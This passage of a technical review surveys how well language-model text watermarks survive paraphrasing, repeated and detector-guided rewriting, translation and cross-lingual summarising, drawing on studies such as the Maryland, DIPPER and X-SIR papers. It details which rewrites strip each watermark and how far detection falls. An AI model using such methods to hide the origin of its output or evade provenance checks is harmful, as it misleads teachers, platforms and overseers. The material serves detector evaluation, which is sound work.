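For the second part of the Maryland study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues paid 14 graduate students to rewrite watermarked passages, removing the watermark while keeping the meaning and approximate length. The students did this better than either GPT-3.5 or DIPPER, but the detector still detected the watermark after about 800 tokens on average (roughly 600 words), at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

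The test conditions favoured the detector. The researchers doubled the bias to δ = 4 for this experiment and chose 60 passages with z-scores above 9 before rewriting. Many ordinary chatbot answers would start with a much weaker watermark.

With δ = 2 instead of δ = 4, the detector would have needed roughly 2.3 times as much text, or an average of around 1,800 tokens instead of 800, if the writers had left the same share of positions intact. This estimate assumes that green tokens have a combined chance of 25% at each position without a watermark. A bias of δ = 2 raises that chance to 71%, a surplus of 46 percentage points, and δ = 4 raises it to 95%, a surplus of 70. The text needed is inversely proportional to the square of the surplus, which gives a factor of (70/46)². Real text includes many positions where the model has less choice, so the true factor could be quite different.

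The researchers also pooled the scores from all the passages each writer had rewritten, so the 800 tokens didn't have to come from a single text. Pooling suits a platform that suspects an account of posting machine-written comments, because the platform can collect everything the account has posted. A teacher usually has one essay. They could pool a student's essays from a whole term, but any essays the student wrote without a chatbot would dilute the watermark.

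Individual writers also differed widely from the average. The detector caught two of them after about 250 tokens, while another escaped detection. Small differences in how much of the watermarked text they reused could explain this. An FPR of 1 in 100,000 requires a z-score of about 4.3. On average, a text reaches that score at 250 tokens if 37% of it is green, and at 800 tokens if 32% is green. A writer who reduced the green share to 28% could submit about 3,800 tokens before reaching the threshold.

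One of the fourteen students didn't finish the task, leaving 13. If one of those 13 evaded detection, the true share of people who could do so might be anywhere from almost none to about a third. The study therefore supports the claim that people usually leave some of a strong KGW watermark behind, but it is too small to show how many determined writers would evade detection.

No later study seems to have repeated the experiment with real people. Li and colleagues, in their work on detecting watermarks under human edits, used a program that swapped synonyms at random to imitate a human editor. Random swaps don't capture how a person rewriting a paragraph can drop a sentence, merge two others or explain the same point in a different way. It is also unclear how well people would do if they knew more about the watermark. Rastogi and Pruthi (2024), in *Revisiting the Robustness of Watermarking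 to Paraphrasing Attacks*, used estimated green lists to guide a paraphrasing model, but they note that they did not study how well people could remove a watermark with the same lists. The Maryland test remains the main evidence about human paraphrasing, though its texts came from models that are now several generations old.

### Searching an archive of outputs

Retrieval from an archive of stored outputs did worse than the watermark in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' copy-paste tests, but as well or better under machine paraphrasing.

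Krishna and colleagues had proposed retrieval a few months earlier as a defence against their own paraphraser. They tried two ways to find a match. BM25, a standard search formula, scores stored texts by the words they share with the submitted one and gives rare words more weight. The other method compares embeddings to find texts with similar meaning. The table shows the share of 300-token paraphrased answers that each method detected at an FPR of 1%, using an archive of 3,000 outputs.

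| Source model and rewriting | KGW watermark | Retrieval by shared words | Retrieval by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, heavy rewording | 71.1% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT2-XL, heavy rewording and reordering | 55.8% | 97.8% | 87.7% |
| OPT-13B, heavy rewording | 65.5% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| OPT-13B, heavy rewording and reordering | 51.4% | 97.3% | 85.3% |

Matching by words worked better than matching by meaning, which is surprising because a paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning and change the words. The likely reason is that retrieval and watermark detection both benefit when a paraphrase reuses words from the original, but retrieval needs less reuse. A KGW detector with h = 1 needs two neighbouring tokens to survive together, while a search engine can use "harbour", "sea", "wall" and "1962" wherever they appear in the new text. Names and dates usually carry little of the watermark,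 but they are especially useful in a search because few other texts contain them.

An archive of 3,000 texts is tiny, so Krishna and colleagues repeated the test with larger ones. In a larger archive, a human-written text is more likely to resemble some stored output by coincidence, so the provider has to require a closer match. As the archive grew from 1 million to 15 million outputs, detection of paraphrased book text fell only from 98.3% to 97.3%, but detection of paraphrased Wikipedia-style text fell from 90.0% to 80.4%. A chatbot that answers millions of requests a day would produce 15 million outputs within days. If detection of Wikipedia-style text kept falling by about 2.5 percentage points with each doubling, it would be roughly 65% for an archive of a billion outputs. That would still be useful, but the advantage over a watermark would be much smaller than in the table.

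Retrieval is most attractive for short texts. With an archive of 2 million outputs, it caught fewer than a quarter of 20-word paraphrases, but its detection rate began to level off at around 50 words. Detecting a watermark after paraphrasing usually takes hundreds of tokens. But retrieval works only for outputs that the provider has stored, so it can't cover an open model that people run on their own computers. Letting outsiders query the archive also creates a privacy risk, because the answers could reveal something about other users' conversations.

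Repeated paraphrasing also weakens retrieval. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, cites an experiment in which five rounds of paraphrasing cut retrieval's detection accuracy by 75%. It is unclear whether the final texts kept their original meaning. If they didn't, the user also lost much of what they wanted to keep, and retrieval's failure to match the texts with the originals would hardly count against it.

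## Paraphrasing with specialised and newer models

The paraphrasers in the Maryland study reused enough of the original wording that a detector could still find the watermark in longer texts. A paraphraser that keeps less of the wording leaves less of the watermark to detect. Researchers have tested several kinds of paraphraser, from a model built for paraphrasing in 2023 to much newer general-purpose models.

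### How DIPPER rewrites a paragraph

Most paraphrasing models available in early 2023 rewrote one sentence at a time. Krishna and colleagues wanted a model that could rework whole paragraphs, so they fine-tuned T5-XXL, a text-to-text model with 11 billion parameters. They trained it on novels that exist in more than one English translation. Two translators express the same paragraph in different words, so each version can serve as a paraphrase of the other. The researchers prepared the training data in four steps:

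1. They matched the sentences of one translation with those of the other by meaning.
2. They took a few neighbouring sentences from the first translation, found their counterparts in the second and shuffled the counterparts.
3. They measured how much the two versions differed in wording and in order, and expressed each difference as a number from 0 to 100.
4. They trained the model to turn the shuffled sentences into the first translator's version, given the two numbers and the surrounding text.

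DIPPER, trained on 6.3 million such pairs, lets users set how much to change the wording and the order of the content. A wording setting of 20 changes roughly a fifth of the words, and raising the order setting moves the content around more.

The table shows how often the KGW detector caught 300-token continuations of Wikipedia passages at a false positive rate of 1%. The last column gives the share of GPT2-XL paraphrases that were at least as close in meaning to the original as two human translations typically are to each other.

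| DIPPER setting | GPT2-XL | OPT-13B | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No paraphrasing | 100% | 99.9% | |
| Wording 20 | 97.1% | 96.2% | 99.2% |
| Wording 40 | 85.8% | 84.8% | 98.4% |
| Wording 60 | 68.9% | 63.7% | 96.9% |
| Wording 60, order 60 | 57.2% | 52.8% | 94.3% |

The watermark survived DIPPER better than it would have survived random word replacement. Replacing 60% of the tokens at random leaves 0.4², or 16%, of the scores intact at h = 1. A text that started at z = 10, about what the original KGW settings give at 300 tokens, would end at 1.6. The detector would catch about a quarter of such texts, but it actually caught more than 60% of the paraphrased ones. DIPPER may have changed fewer words than the setting implies, and paraphrasers also tend to change words in clusters, which leaves longer stretches intact.

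### Repeated paraphrasing

Krishna and colleagues paraphrased each text only once because they expected further rounds to change its meaning too much. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) paraphrased 1,000 watermarked news passages of about 300 tokens and fed each paraphrase back into the paraphraser up to five times.

For KGW-watermarked text from OPT-13B, one round of paraphrasing with DIPPER lowered the true positive rate from 99.8% to 80.7% at a false positive rate of 1%, and one round with the general-purpose LLaMA-2-7B-Chat lowered it to 54.6%. After two rounds the rate was below 50% in every setting, and after five it was below 20%. If the attacker could also query the detector and keep the lowest-scoring of the five versions, the rate for text from OPT-1.3B fell to 4.0%.

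They give per-round figures for a different watermark, which takes its random numbers from a long secret sequence. In that test, Llama-2-7B paraphrased text from the larger Llama-2-13B. The other two columns come from a separate study of KGW-watermarked text, in which paid raters judged whether a paraphrase kept all or nearly all of the original information.

| Round | Detected (secret-sequence watermark) | Meaning kept, DIPPER | Meaning kept, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat |
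|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | | |
| 1 | 53.2% | 70% | 92% |
| 2 | 35.6% | 77% | 85% |
| 3 | 32.2% | 63% | 80% |
| 4 | 29.2% | 80% | 78% |
| 5 | 26.4% | 61% | 80% |

The watermark weakened mostly in the first two rounds of paraphrasing. A paraphraser probably leaves the same names and set phrases unchanged each time, so later rounds change little more.

Sadasivan and colleagues describe the loss of quality as slight. Each percentage for meaning is based on about 60 ratings, so differences of a few points between rounds are not reliable. The change is clearer in the worst ratings. Raters judged that DIPPER paraphrases had lost most of the original information in none of the ratings after one round, but in 17.5% after five. In one published example, an operation to remove a boy's appendix becomes the removal of "a large primary cancer and five smaller growths". Perplexity rose from 5.2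 to 8.7 with DIPPER and to 10.5 with LLaMA-2-7B-Chat.

They also paraphrased passages from a reading test and found that a language model could answer 95.5% to 97% of the questions, compared with 97% before paraphrasing. This is weak evidence that the facts survived. The prompt gave the model the correct answer and asked whether its own answer matched, so it may have answered yes even when the paraphrase had lost the relevant fact.

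The 75% drop in retrieval accuracy that *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* cites comes from the same experiments. A later revision of the study gives a smaller drop, from 100% to just under 60%.

### Newer models need only one round

Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VOW*, compared six watermarks under three attacks. Their own scheme, VOW, is a variant of KGW with h = 2 that lets an organisation have a text checked without showing it to the provider. They compared it with:

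- KGW with h = 1, and KGW with the self-hash rule and h = 4
- RDF, the secret-sequence watermark from the repeated-paraphrasing table
- UPV, which uses one neural network to colour the tokens and another to recognise watermarked text
- PDW, which hides a cryptographic signature in about 1,000 tokens

A small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, wrote the texts by answering questions in simple language. In the first attack, a program replaced 30% of the nouns, verbs and other eligible words. It chose each substitute from 15 likely words predicted for that position by DistilBERT, a small language model. The other two attacks each rewrote the whole text once, one using GPT-3.5 and the other using the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna.

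After the word replacement, the detectors for VOW, UPV and both versions of KGW still caught more than 85% of the texts, given enough tokens. The detection rate for RDF stayed below 70%, and PDW failed because the edits broke its signature. The formula for random replacement helps to explain why VOW remained detectable. If half of the words were eligible, the program replaced 15% of the total, which leaves 0.85³, or 61%, of the scores intact at h = 2. The detector can compensate for that loss by reading 2.7 times as much text.

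Paraphrasing reduced detection far more. At a nominal false positive rate of 1%, VOW's detector caught fewer than 10% of the texts after either model had rewritten them. Narrowing the context to h = 1 or widening it to h = 4 didn't raise detection above 10%. For both versions of KGW, the AUC was below 0.8 after GPT-3.5 rewrote the texts. Luan and colleagues conclude that none of the six schemes remained reliably detectable. Bahri and Wieting's near-chance result with Gemini 1.5 Pro is consistent with this.

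The paraphrases stayed close to the originals in length and overall meaning. GPT-5.6 Luna's versions of the VOW and KGW texts were 6% to 7% longer than the originals, while the Maryland paraphrases were shorter. The paraphrases' embeddings had a similarity of about 0.89 to 0.90 with those of the originals, compared with about 0.94 after word replacement. The similarity could remain high even if a date or name had changed, and no human readers checked the texts.

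### Whether longer texts restore detection

These results seem to contradict the 2023 finding that detection recovers by 600 tokens. Luan and colleagues used the same KGW strength, the same instructions to GPT-3.5 and texts of similar length. They list several possible reasons, including a different source model, different questions and changes to GPT-3.5, but they can't tell which mattered. The original watermark doesn't seem to have been weak, since before any attack the VOW and KGW detectors caught more than 99% of texts with 300 scored tokens, even at a nominal false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

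That figure allows a rough estimate of how much of VOW's watermark survived paraphrasing:

1. A detection rate of 99% at such a strict threshold implies an average z-score of at least 6.6 at 300 tokens, or 8.5 at 500.
2. A detection rate below 10% at a false positive rate of 1% implies an average of about 1 or less.
3. If the paraphrased texts had about 500 tokens, no more than about 12% of the signal was left.

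With 12% left, the average text would need about 2,500 tokens to reach the 1% threshold and about 7,300 to reach z = 4. An essay is usually shorter than that, but a platform could collect that much text from one account. These lengths are minimums, because the true remainder may be smaller or zero. Real scores also vary more than they would under the bell curve.

The harbour sentence from the discussion of the Maryland study shows how quickly the remaining watermark signal can disappear. In the earlier paraphrase, six of the 17 words kept their scores at h = 1. A more thorough paraphrase might read: "Because money for fixing the coastal defences ran out, the municipality ended port operations in 1962." Only "1962" still follows the same word as before. If 75% of the original was green, a text made of such sentences would be about 28% green and would need roughly 3,000 tokens to reach z =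 4, compared with about 100 for the earlier paraphrase. At h = 2, no word keeps its score, so a longer text would not help.

In VOW's results, watermarks with wider contexts were harder to detect after GPT-5.6 Luna rewrote the text, as expected. The scores of watermarked texts remained most distinct from those of unmarked texts at a context width of h = 1, less so at h = 2 and hardly at all at h = 4.

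After GPT-5.6 Luna rewrote the text, UPV's true positive rate was highest for short excerpts and approached zero as the detector read more tokens. Luan and colleagues don't explain this, but the likely cause is a fixed threshold, as with SynthID-Text under character edits. UPV's second network gives the whole text a single score and compares it with 0.5, whatever the length. Some short excerpts exceed 0.5 by luck, but longer texts rarely do if the typical score is below 0.5. Length therefore helps detection only if some of the watermark survives and the detector can add up weak evidence.

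### A watermark with a fixed list in the model's weights

In another 2026 experiment, more of the watermark survived a single rewrite. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) introduces a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts. A router picks a few of them to process each token. In the WoE method, three secretly chosen experts are trained to favour tokens from a fixed green list. To check a text, the owner runs it through a copy of the model, finds the positions where those experts were active and counts the green tokens that follow. The detector compares this count with the number expected from an unmarked version of the model.

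Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from another family, paraphrased texts of about 300 tokens. The table gives true positive rates at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Marked model | Before paraphrasing | After paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 95.3% | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 91.6% | 57.0% |

The detector flagged at most 1.1% of unmarked texts after the same model had paraphrased them, so paraphrasing didn't cause extra false alarms. The paraphrases stayed close to their sources, averaging 0.63 on a similarity scale where unrelated texts score about 0 and identical texts score 1. Two separate answers to the same prompt averaged 0.13.

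WoE's fixed green list probably helped its watermark survive, because a green word stays green if the paraphraser keeps it. The word still counts only if the text before it activates a marked expert. In VOW, the paraphraser must also keep the two tokens before the word. But the paraphrasers differed, and a stronger one than Qwen2.5-7B might have removed more of WoE's watermark.

Unlike VOW's results, these suggest that detection could recover in longer texts. If the scores follow a bell curve, detection rates of 34.9% and 57.0% correspond to average scores of about 1.9 and 2.5, which would double in texts four times as long. At 1,200 tokens, the detector would then catch more than 90% of the paraphrases from either model. This estimate is optimistic, because WoE's scores vary more than the curve assumes, and te Lintelo and colleagues tested the effect of length only on unparaphrased texts.

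### Rewriting under the guidance of a detector

An attacker can also use a detector to steer the rewriting, as Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues did in *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025). While a language model rewrites a passage, a detector of machine-written text scores the possible next words, and the system chooses ones that make the passage look more human. The method greatly reduced detection on average across several types of detector, including watermark detectors.

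The classifier doesn't have the watermark's key, so it can't distinguish green tokens from red ones. Any damage to the watermark must come from the rewriting, perhaps because the guidance pushes the paraphraser away from wording it would otherwise have copied. The attack shows that one rewrite can weaken both a classifier and a watermark, so a provider can't assume that one will detect text that the other misses.

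### Semantic watermarks

Semantic watermarks should in principle survive paraphrasing better than other designs, but neither Luan and colleagues nor te Lintelo and colleagues tested one. The conclusion that no tested scheme remained detectable therefore doesn't apply to semantic watermarks. SemStamp, a semantic watermark, withstood paraphrasing better than KGW in its designers' tests, which used paraphrasers available in 2023, including GPT-3.5. It is not known how well it would withstand paraphrasing by GPT-5.6 Luna.

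In a scheme like SIR, a reused word can keep its colour even when its neighbours change. Ten of the 17 words in the milder harbour paraphrase also occur in the original sentence. If they all kept their colours, a text made of such sentences would be 54% green, compared with 43% for KGW at h = 1. However, that paraphrase moves the sea wall from the end of the sentence to the beginning, so the text before "sea" no longer mentions the council or the harbour. This changes the meaning of the preceding text, and the colours may change too. New words such as "municipality" are also a problem unless the scheme gives words of similar meaning similar colours, as Schäfer and colleagues propose.

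Sentence-level schemes such as SemStamp don't depend on individual words, but each sentence provides only one piece of evidence. If a quarter of the possible meanings are permitted at each point and all 20 sentences of a text comply, the z-score is (20 − 5) / √3.75, or 7.7. Suppose that after paraphrasing, each sentence has a 60% chance of staying in the same region of meaning.

- If the permitted regions depend on the previous sentence, both sentences must stay in place, which happens 36% of the time. About 10 sentences still comply, including those that do so by chance, and z falls to 2.8.
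- If the regions don't depend on the previous sentence, as in SAMARK, about 14 sentences comply and z falls to 4.6.

The 60% figure is an illustration, and it assumes that the paraphraser keeps the sentence boundaries, although a thorough rewrite may merge or split sentences. The advantage over KGW should hold when a paraphraser rewords the original sentence by sentence, but shrink when it reorganises the argument.

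### Whether an attacker needs the marked model at all

In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues argued that someone with an unwatermarked model as good as the watermarked one has no reason to remove a watermark, but few people had such a model then. Te Lintelo and colleagues have since been able to choose eight open mixture-of-experts models for their tests, from developers including OpenAI, NVIDIA and Alibaba. They point out that anyone who runs a model from its weights can leave out a watermark that the provider adds during sampling.

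For routine writing, the argument is therefore stronger than it was. A student can get a competent essay from an open model, but this doesn't make watermarks more effective, because the student avoids the watermark entirely. Sadasivan and colleagues observe that watermarking can prevent misuse only if all the major models carry a watermark.

They also explain why someone might still remove a watermark. The marked model may be more capable, or its provider may have fine-tuned it for a particular task. The attacker can then have a weaker, unmarked model reword the answer, which can work because restating a solution is easier than finding it.

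The experiments are weaker evidence about this case than their results suggest. GPT-5.6 Luna is far more capable than the 3-billion-parameter model whose text it rewrote, so someone with access to it would gain nothing by starting from the smaller model's answer. Qwen2.5-7B is itself a small model, and the text it rewrote also came from small models. To test the argument properly, researchers would need to have a weak model paraphrase the watermarked output of a much stronger one, then check whether the result was still better than what the weak model would write by itself.

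The closest evidence comes from Krishna and colleagues, who used DIPPER to paraphrase text from a GPT-3.5 model with 175 billion parameters. At the strongest setting, 88.4% of the paraphrased Wikipedia continuations and 98.3% of the paraphrased answers to questions passed their test for preserved meaning. The source text had no watermark, so the experiment measures only how well paraphrasing preserves meaning. It suggests that a model much smaller than the one that wrote the text can reword ordinary prose without losing its general meaning. Paraphrasing a mathematical proof or a legal argument is riskier, because one altered condition can make it worthless. Sadasivan and colleagues similarly note that an attacker can accept more errors in a social media post than in a news article.

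The paraphraser may also add a watermark of its own. Krishna and colleagues point out that if the attacker uses another company's chatbot, that company's detector may recognise the new text, so they expected sophisticated attackers to run a private paraphraser. A method like WoE could in principle mark open models too, because the watermark is in the weights and remains when someone else controls the sampling. But further training weakens it. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary web text, the detector caught only 60% to 66% of the texts. Developers would also have to keep the unmarked weights secret, and attackers could still paraphrase with unwatermarked models that are already public.

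## Translation and summarising across languages

A thorough paraphrase may still share names and set phrases with the original, but a translation shares almost no tokens with it. Suppose a chatbot writes "The city council closed the old harbour in 1962", and a user translates this into German as "Der Stadtrat schloss 1962 den alten Hafen". Only the date carries over. Under KGW with h = 1, even the date's colour is left to chance, because it now follows "schloss" instead of "in". With a fixed list, "1962" keeps its colour, but "Hafen" matches the colour of "harbour" only by chance.

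Researchers use the term "translation attack" for several procedures, and each leaves the detector something different to work with.

| Procedure | What the detector receives | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| One-way translation | The watermarked text in another language | Names, numbers and any signal tied to meaning |
| Round-trip translation | The text back in its original language | The same, plus any original wording that the second translation restores |
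| Asking in a second language | A translation of an answer that the model wrote in that language | The same as for one-way translation |
| Translation with summarising | A much shorter text in either language | Traces of the same signals, spread over fewer tokens |

### One-way translation

He, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?*, had Baichuan-7B and Llama-2-7B write 200-token answers to 500 English prompts. They tested KGW, Unbias and a version of SIR with a multilingual embedding model, and used GPT-3.5 to translate the answers into Chinese, Japanese, French and German.

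Translation changed the texts' watermark scores by an average of 90% to 93% of the original score for KGW, 97% to 98% for Unbias and 84% to 90% for SIR. The average would be 100% if translation reduced every score to zero. A text's score before translation was also only weakly correlated with its score afterwards, with average correlations between 0.05 and 0.28. The watermarks survived no better in French and German than in Chinese and Japanese, although French and German share far more words with English.

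In a newer comparison, Schäfer and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase or translate 200-token texts from Llama-3.2-3B. The table gives true positive rates at a nominal false positive rate of 1%. DEW is their own scheme, shown at its stronger setting, and k-SemStamp is a successor to SemStamp.

| Watermark | What the bias depends on | Paraphrased | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | Preceding tokens | 19.9% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
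| Unbias | Preceding tokens | 20.7% | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| k-SemStamp | Meaning of each sentence | 24.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| ATW | Meaning of the preceding text | 64.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| SIR | Meaning of the preceding text | 63.1% | 21.1% | 18.0% |
| X-SIR | The same, with words grouped by meaning | 58.6% | 29.3% | 21.3% |
| DEW | Meaning of the preceding text and of each candidate token | 54.3% | 52.1% | 29.9% |

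ATW resisted paraphrasing best but was nearly useless after translation, so a scheme that resists one may not resist the other. DEW did best after translation because it gives similar biases to tokens with similar meanings, and its multilingual encoder can match a German context with an English one.

The false positive rate is only nominal because Schäfer and colleagues set the thresholds on unmarked English text. They warn that the actual rate may be different in German or French, and the Unbias result suggests that it is different in German. Unbias hashes exact tokens, so hardly any of its signal should remain after translation, yet the detector flagged 17% of the German texts. Some of the detections listed for SIR, X-SIR and DEW may also be false positives that would occur with any German text.

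### Round-trip translation

Translating a text back into English can restore much of the original wording. A translator given "Der Stadtrat schloss 1962 den alten Hafen" will probably write "The city council closed the old port in 1962", or even the exact original. The chatbot and the translator both tend to produce the most natural English for the same content, so they often use the same words. In the version with "port", six of the eight words after the first "The" still follow the same word as before, so they keep their KGW scores at h = 1. A paraphraser, by contrast, is told to change the wording.

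*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), which introduced the secret-sequence watermark, reports that translating watermarked text into French or Russian and back often left large chunks of it intact. The Russian round trip removed more of the signal than the French one, and after it only the detector that uses edit distance to align the text with the secret sequence still worked reliably. Longer texts didn't make the KGW watermark easier to detect and sometimes made it harder, possibly because long passages are harder to translate consistently.

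In *Mark My Words* (2023), the benchmark by Piet and colleagues, paraphrasing with GPT-3.5 removed the two best watermarks at least 60% of the time. Translating the text into Russian and back succeeded less than 20% of the time at all but one of the sampling temperatures tested. However, paraphrasing with DIPPER was only slightly more effective than translation, so the advantage of paraphrasing depended on the paraphraser.

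*ChainMark* (2026) measures how much of a watermark survives a given amount of rewriting. Its watermark depends on pairs of neighbouring tokens, as KGW does at h = 1. The experiment translated 300 texts of 200 tokens through French, German, Russian and Chinese and back. When the round trip changed a share p of the tokens, at least (1 − p)² of the z-score survived, which is the fraction that random replacement would leave. In a separate test through Chinese, with a looser version of the watermark, 23% to 27% of the z-score survived. By the same formula, the translator must have changed roughly half of the tokens or more, and the detector would need about 16 times as much text to reach the original score.

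Guo, Smith and Uchendu (2025) found the opposite order in *Signature vs. Substance*. They watermarked text from OPT-1.3B, then either paraphrased it with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model or translated it into French and back with a multilingual model of the same size. The figures are AUCs.

| Watermark | Before | Paraphrased | Through French and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
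| Unbias | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| EWD | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| SIR | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

EWD is a green-list watermark whose detector gives more weight to tokens where the model had more choice. The translator is a likely reason for the reversal. A small general-purpose model may translate loosely or drop content in each direction of the round trip, so the final English would keep less of the original wording. The damage from translation therefore depends on the translator, and a better one may remove less of the watermark.

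That also makes round trips an easy test for a semantic watermark. *DenMark* (2026) describes such a watermark for diffusion language models, which fill in the tokens of a text in flexible order instead of strictly from left to right. After GPT-4o-mini translated texts from LLaDA-8B into Chinese and back, the detector still caught about 95% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. This result is weak evidence about how well the detector works on a text that stays in Chinese.

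### Asking in a second language

He and colleagues also proposed a cross-lingual attack in which the user translates the question into a second language, has the model answer in that language, and translates the answer into English. The English that reaches the detector comes entirely from the translator, so there is no original English wording to restore. Like the emoji attack, this method can't be applied to a finished text.

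They tested this on 500 English summarising tasks and 500 English questions. Baichuan-7B answered in Chinese, and GPT-3.5 did the translating. The answers averaged about 200 tokens. The AUC fell to 0.61 for KGW, 0.54 for Unbias and 0.67 for SIR, lower than after paraphrasing or round-trip translation with the same GPT-3.5 model. If scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.61 corresponds to an average z-score of about 0.4. Even if that came entirely from the watermark and not from a difference between the languages, the average text would need about 20,000 tokens to reach z = 4.

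The attack did little harm to the answers. The KGW texts' score for word overlap with reference answers rose from 14.2 to 19.0 for summaries and fell from 19.0 to 18.2 for questions. He and colleagues suspect that Baichuan writes better in Chinese. A model weaker in the second language would give the attacker a worse answer.

### Grouping words by meaning

He and colleagues identify two conditions for a watermark to cross languages. Words with the same meaning must have the same colour, and contexts with the same meaning must produce the same green list. SIR with a multilingual embedding model approximately meets the second condition but not the first. Their defence, X-SIR, adds the first:

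1. It takes every token in the model's vocabulary and links two tokens whenever a bilingual dictionary lists them as translations.
2. It puts all tokens connected by such links, directly or through others, into one cluster. "House", "maison" and "casa" would end up together.
3. It computes a bias for each cluster from the meaning of the preceding text and adds it to the score of every token in the cluster.

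X-SIR uses a dictionary to cluster words with their translations, so if the watermark favours "house" and a translator writes "maison", the detector can still count the word as favoured. For texts translated into Chinese or Japanese and for the cross-lingual attack, X-SIR raised the AUC by 0.22 on average compared with SIR, and the true positive rate by 45 percentage points at a lenient false positive rate of 10%. It helped much less for French and German, which Baichuan's vocabulary covers poorly. The dictionary contains whole words, so any word that the tokenizer splits into pieces is left out of the clusters.

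### People who only want a translation

Someone may translate a chatbot's English answer into Arabic for a relative and edit a few sentences without knowing that the text was watermarked. In *Uncovering the Hidden Threat of Text Watermarking from Users with Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Al Ghanim, Xue and colleagues (2025) point out that studies of deliberate attacks overlook such users. They tested translation between English and Arabic, Chinese or Indonesian, with optional paraphrasing and translation back.

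One-way translation weakened all four watermarks in the study. In the worst cases, the AUC was 0.55 for KGW and 0.57 for Unigram. Aaronson's scheme, with a context of four tokens, also did badly. X-SIR was more robust, but it lost more of its signal when the text stayed in the new language than when an attacker translated it back into English. Detection worked better for translations into English than out of it, apparently because X-SIR's clusters group English words more consistently.

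X-SIR also reduced text quality in this study, which used twice X-SIR's original bias. A language model compared marked and unmarked answers, and rated the X-SIR text at least as good as the unmarked text in 26% to 35% of cases, depending on the language, compared with 47% to 57% for KGW.

Unless the translation program adds its own watermark, a negative detector result doesn't show whether a user is innocent or hiding the source.

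### Languages with few tokens of their own

Most of a tokenizer's vocabulary comes from languages that are common in its training data. In *Is Multilingual LLM Watermarking Truly Multilingual?*, Mohamed and Gubri (2025) found that only 0.13% of the Hebrew words in their dictionary were single tokens in one vocabulary. Clustering can group almost no words in a language with so few single-token words.

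They extended X-SIR's dictionary to 17 languages, had Aya-23 8B write English texts, and translated them with Google Translate. The last column of AUCs below is for STEAM, their own detection method, on KGW text.

| Translated into | KGW | X-SIR | STEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.746 | 0.791 | 0.976 |
| Korean | 0.730 | 0.719 | 0.968 |
| Hindi | 0.614 | 0.616 | 0.978 |
| Bengali | 0.667 | 0.622 | 0.978 |
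| Tamil | 0.575 | 0.560 | 0.967 |

In Tamil, X-SIR did slightly worse than KGW, which isn't designed to work across languages. The amount of training data in a language is only a rough guide to how well X-SIR does, though. It scored 0.762 in Vietnamese, which Mohamed and Gubri class as low-resource, but only 0.679 in Japanese.

STEAM translates a suspicious text back before checking it for a watermark, because translators tend to restore the original wording. Since the provider may not know which language the model wrote in, STEAM searches 133 languages, trying up to 20 per text, and keeps the highest score. Before comparing the scores, it corrects each one for the usual share of green tokens in human writing in that language. Without this correction, some languages would look watermarked by accident. In the Tamil texts, a single token made up 21.5% of all tokens under one tokenizer, so whether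 that token was green could shift the score considerably.

STEAM worked even when the attacker and the detector used different translators, with AUCs above 0.94 in every combination. An extra translation through a third language lowered the average AUC to 0.884. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, STEAM detected only 46% to 66% of the translated texts, depending on the language, compared with 5% to 21% for X-SIR.

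A provider also has to choose thresholds language by language. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested untranslated text in 11 languages. For text that Qwen2.5-7B wrote with the X-SIR watermark, a detector using one threshold for all languages caught 82% of Hindi texts but only 17% of English texts. Separate thresholds raised the average detection rate from 21.5% to 79.4%. A low detection rate after translation can therefore result from a badly chosen threshold as well as a lost watermark.

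### Summarising in another language

In *CLSA*, Ganesan (2025) used a program to translate each watermarked text into another language, summarise it to 15–25% of its length and, in one version, translate the summary back. Ganesan tested four watermarks in Amharic, Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and Swahili, with 300 texts per language.

In the main comparison, X-SIR's AUC was 0.827 after paraphrasing, 0.823 after the cross-lingual attack through Chinese and 0.53 after cross-lingual summarising. Ganesan concludes that summarising across languages erases the watermark signal that survives translation. But cutting a text to a fifth of its length would make detection harder even if every remaining token kept its watermark.

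Assuming that scores follow a bell curve gives a rough estimate of this effect. An AUC of 0.823 puts the average marked text about 1.3 standard deviations above the average unmarked one. If both kinds of text shrink to 20% of their length, that gap is multiplied by √0.2, which reduces it to about 0.6 and the AUC to 0.66. Summaries of 15% to 25% of the original length would give AUCs of 0.64 to 0.68. Length alone could therefore explain slightly more than half of the fall from 0.823 to 0.53. The rest may come from the summariser's new wording, lost content or differences between the test texts.

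Comparing the summaries with translations cut to the same length, and with summaries written in the original language, would help to separate these causes. Ganesan reports neither comparison, so the experiment can't show that changing the language made the summaries harder to detect.

Some of the AUCs are also suspiciously low, such as X-SIR's 0.433 in Amharic and 0.444 in Spanish after translation back. An erased watermark should give an AUC near 0.5, and with 300 marked and 300 unmarked texts, chance would rarely move it by more than 0.05. The summaries therefore probably differed from the unmarked texts in some other way that affected the detector, such as length or vocabulary. Ganesan reports more damage in languages with little training data, but X-SIR's AUCs before translation back barely support this (0.493 in Amharic, 0.510 in Spanish and 0.539 in Chinese).

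The method also shortens the text, turning a 600-word essay into a summary of 90 to 150 words. Ganesan checked the quality of the summaries only by their length and by informal reading. A summary is no use to a student who must hand in the full essay, but it may suit a website that publishes short news items in several languages.

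## Paraphrasers trained against a known watermark

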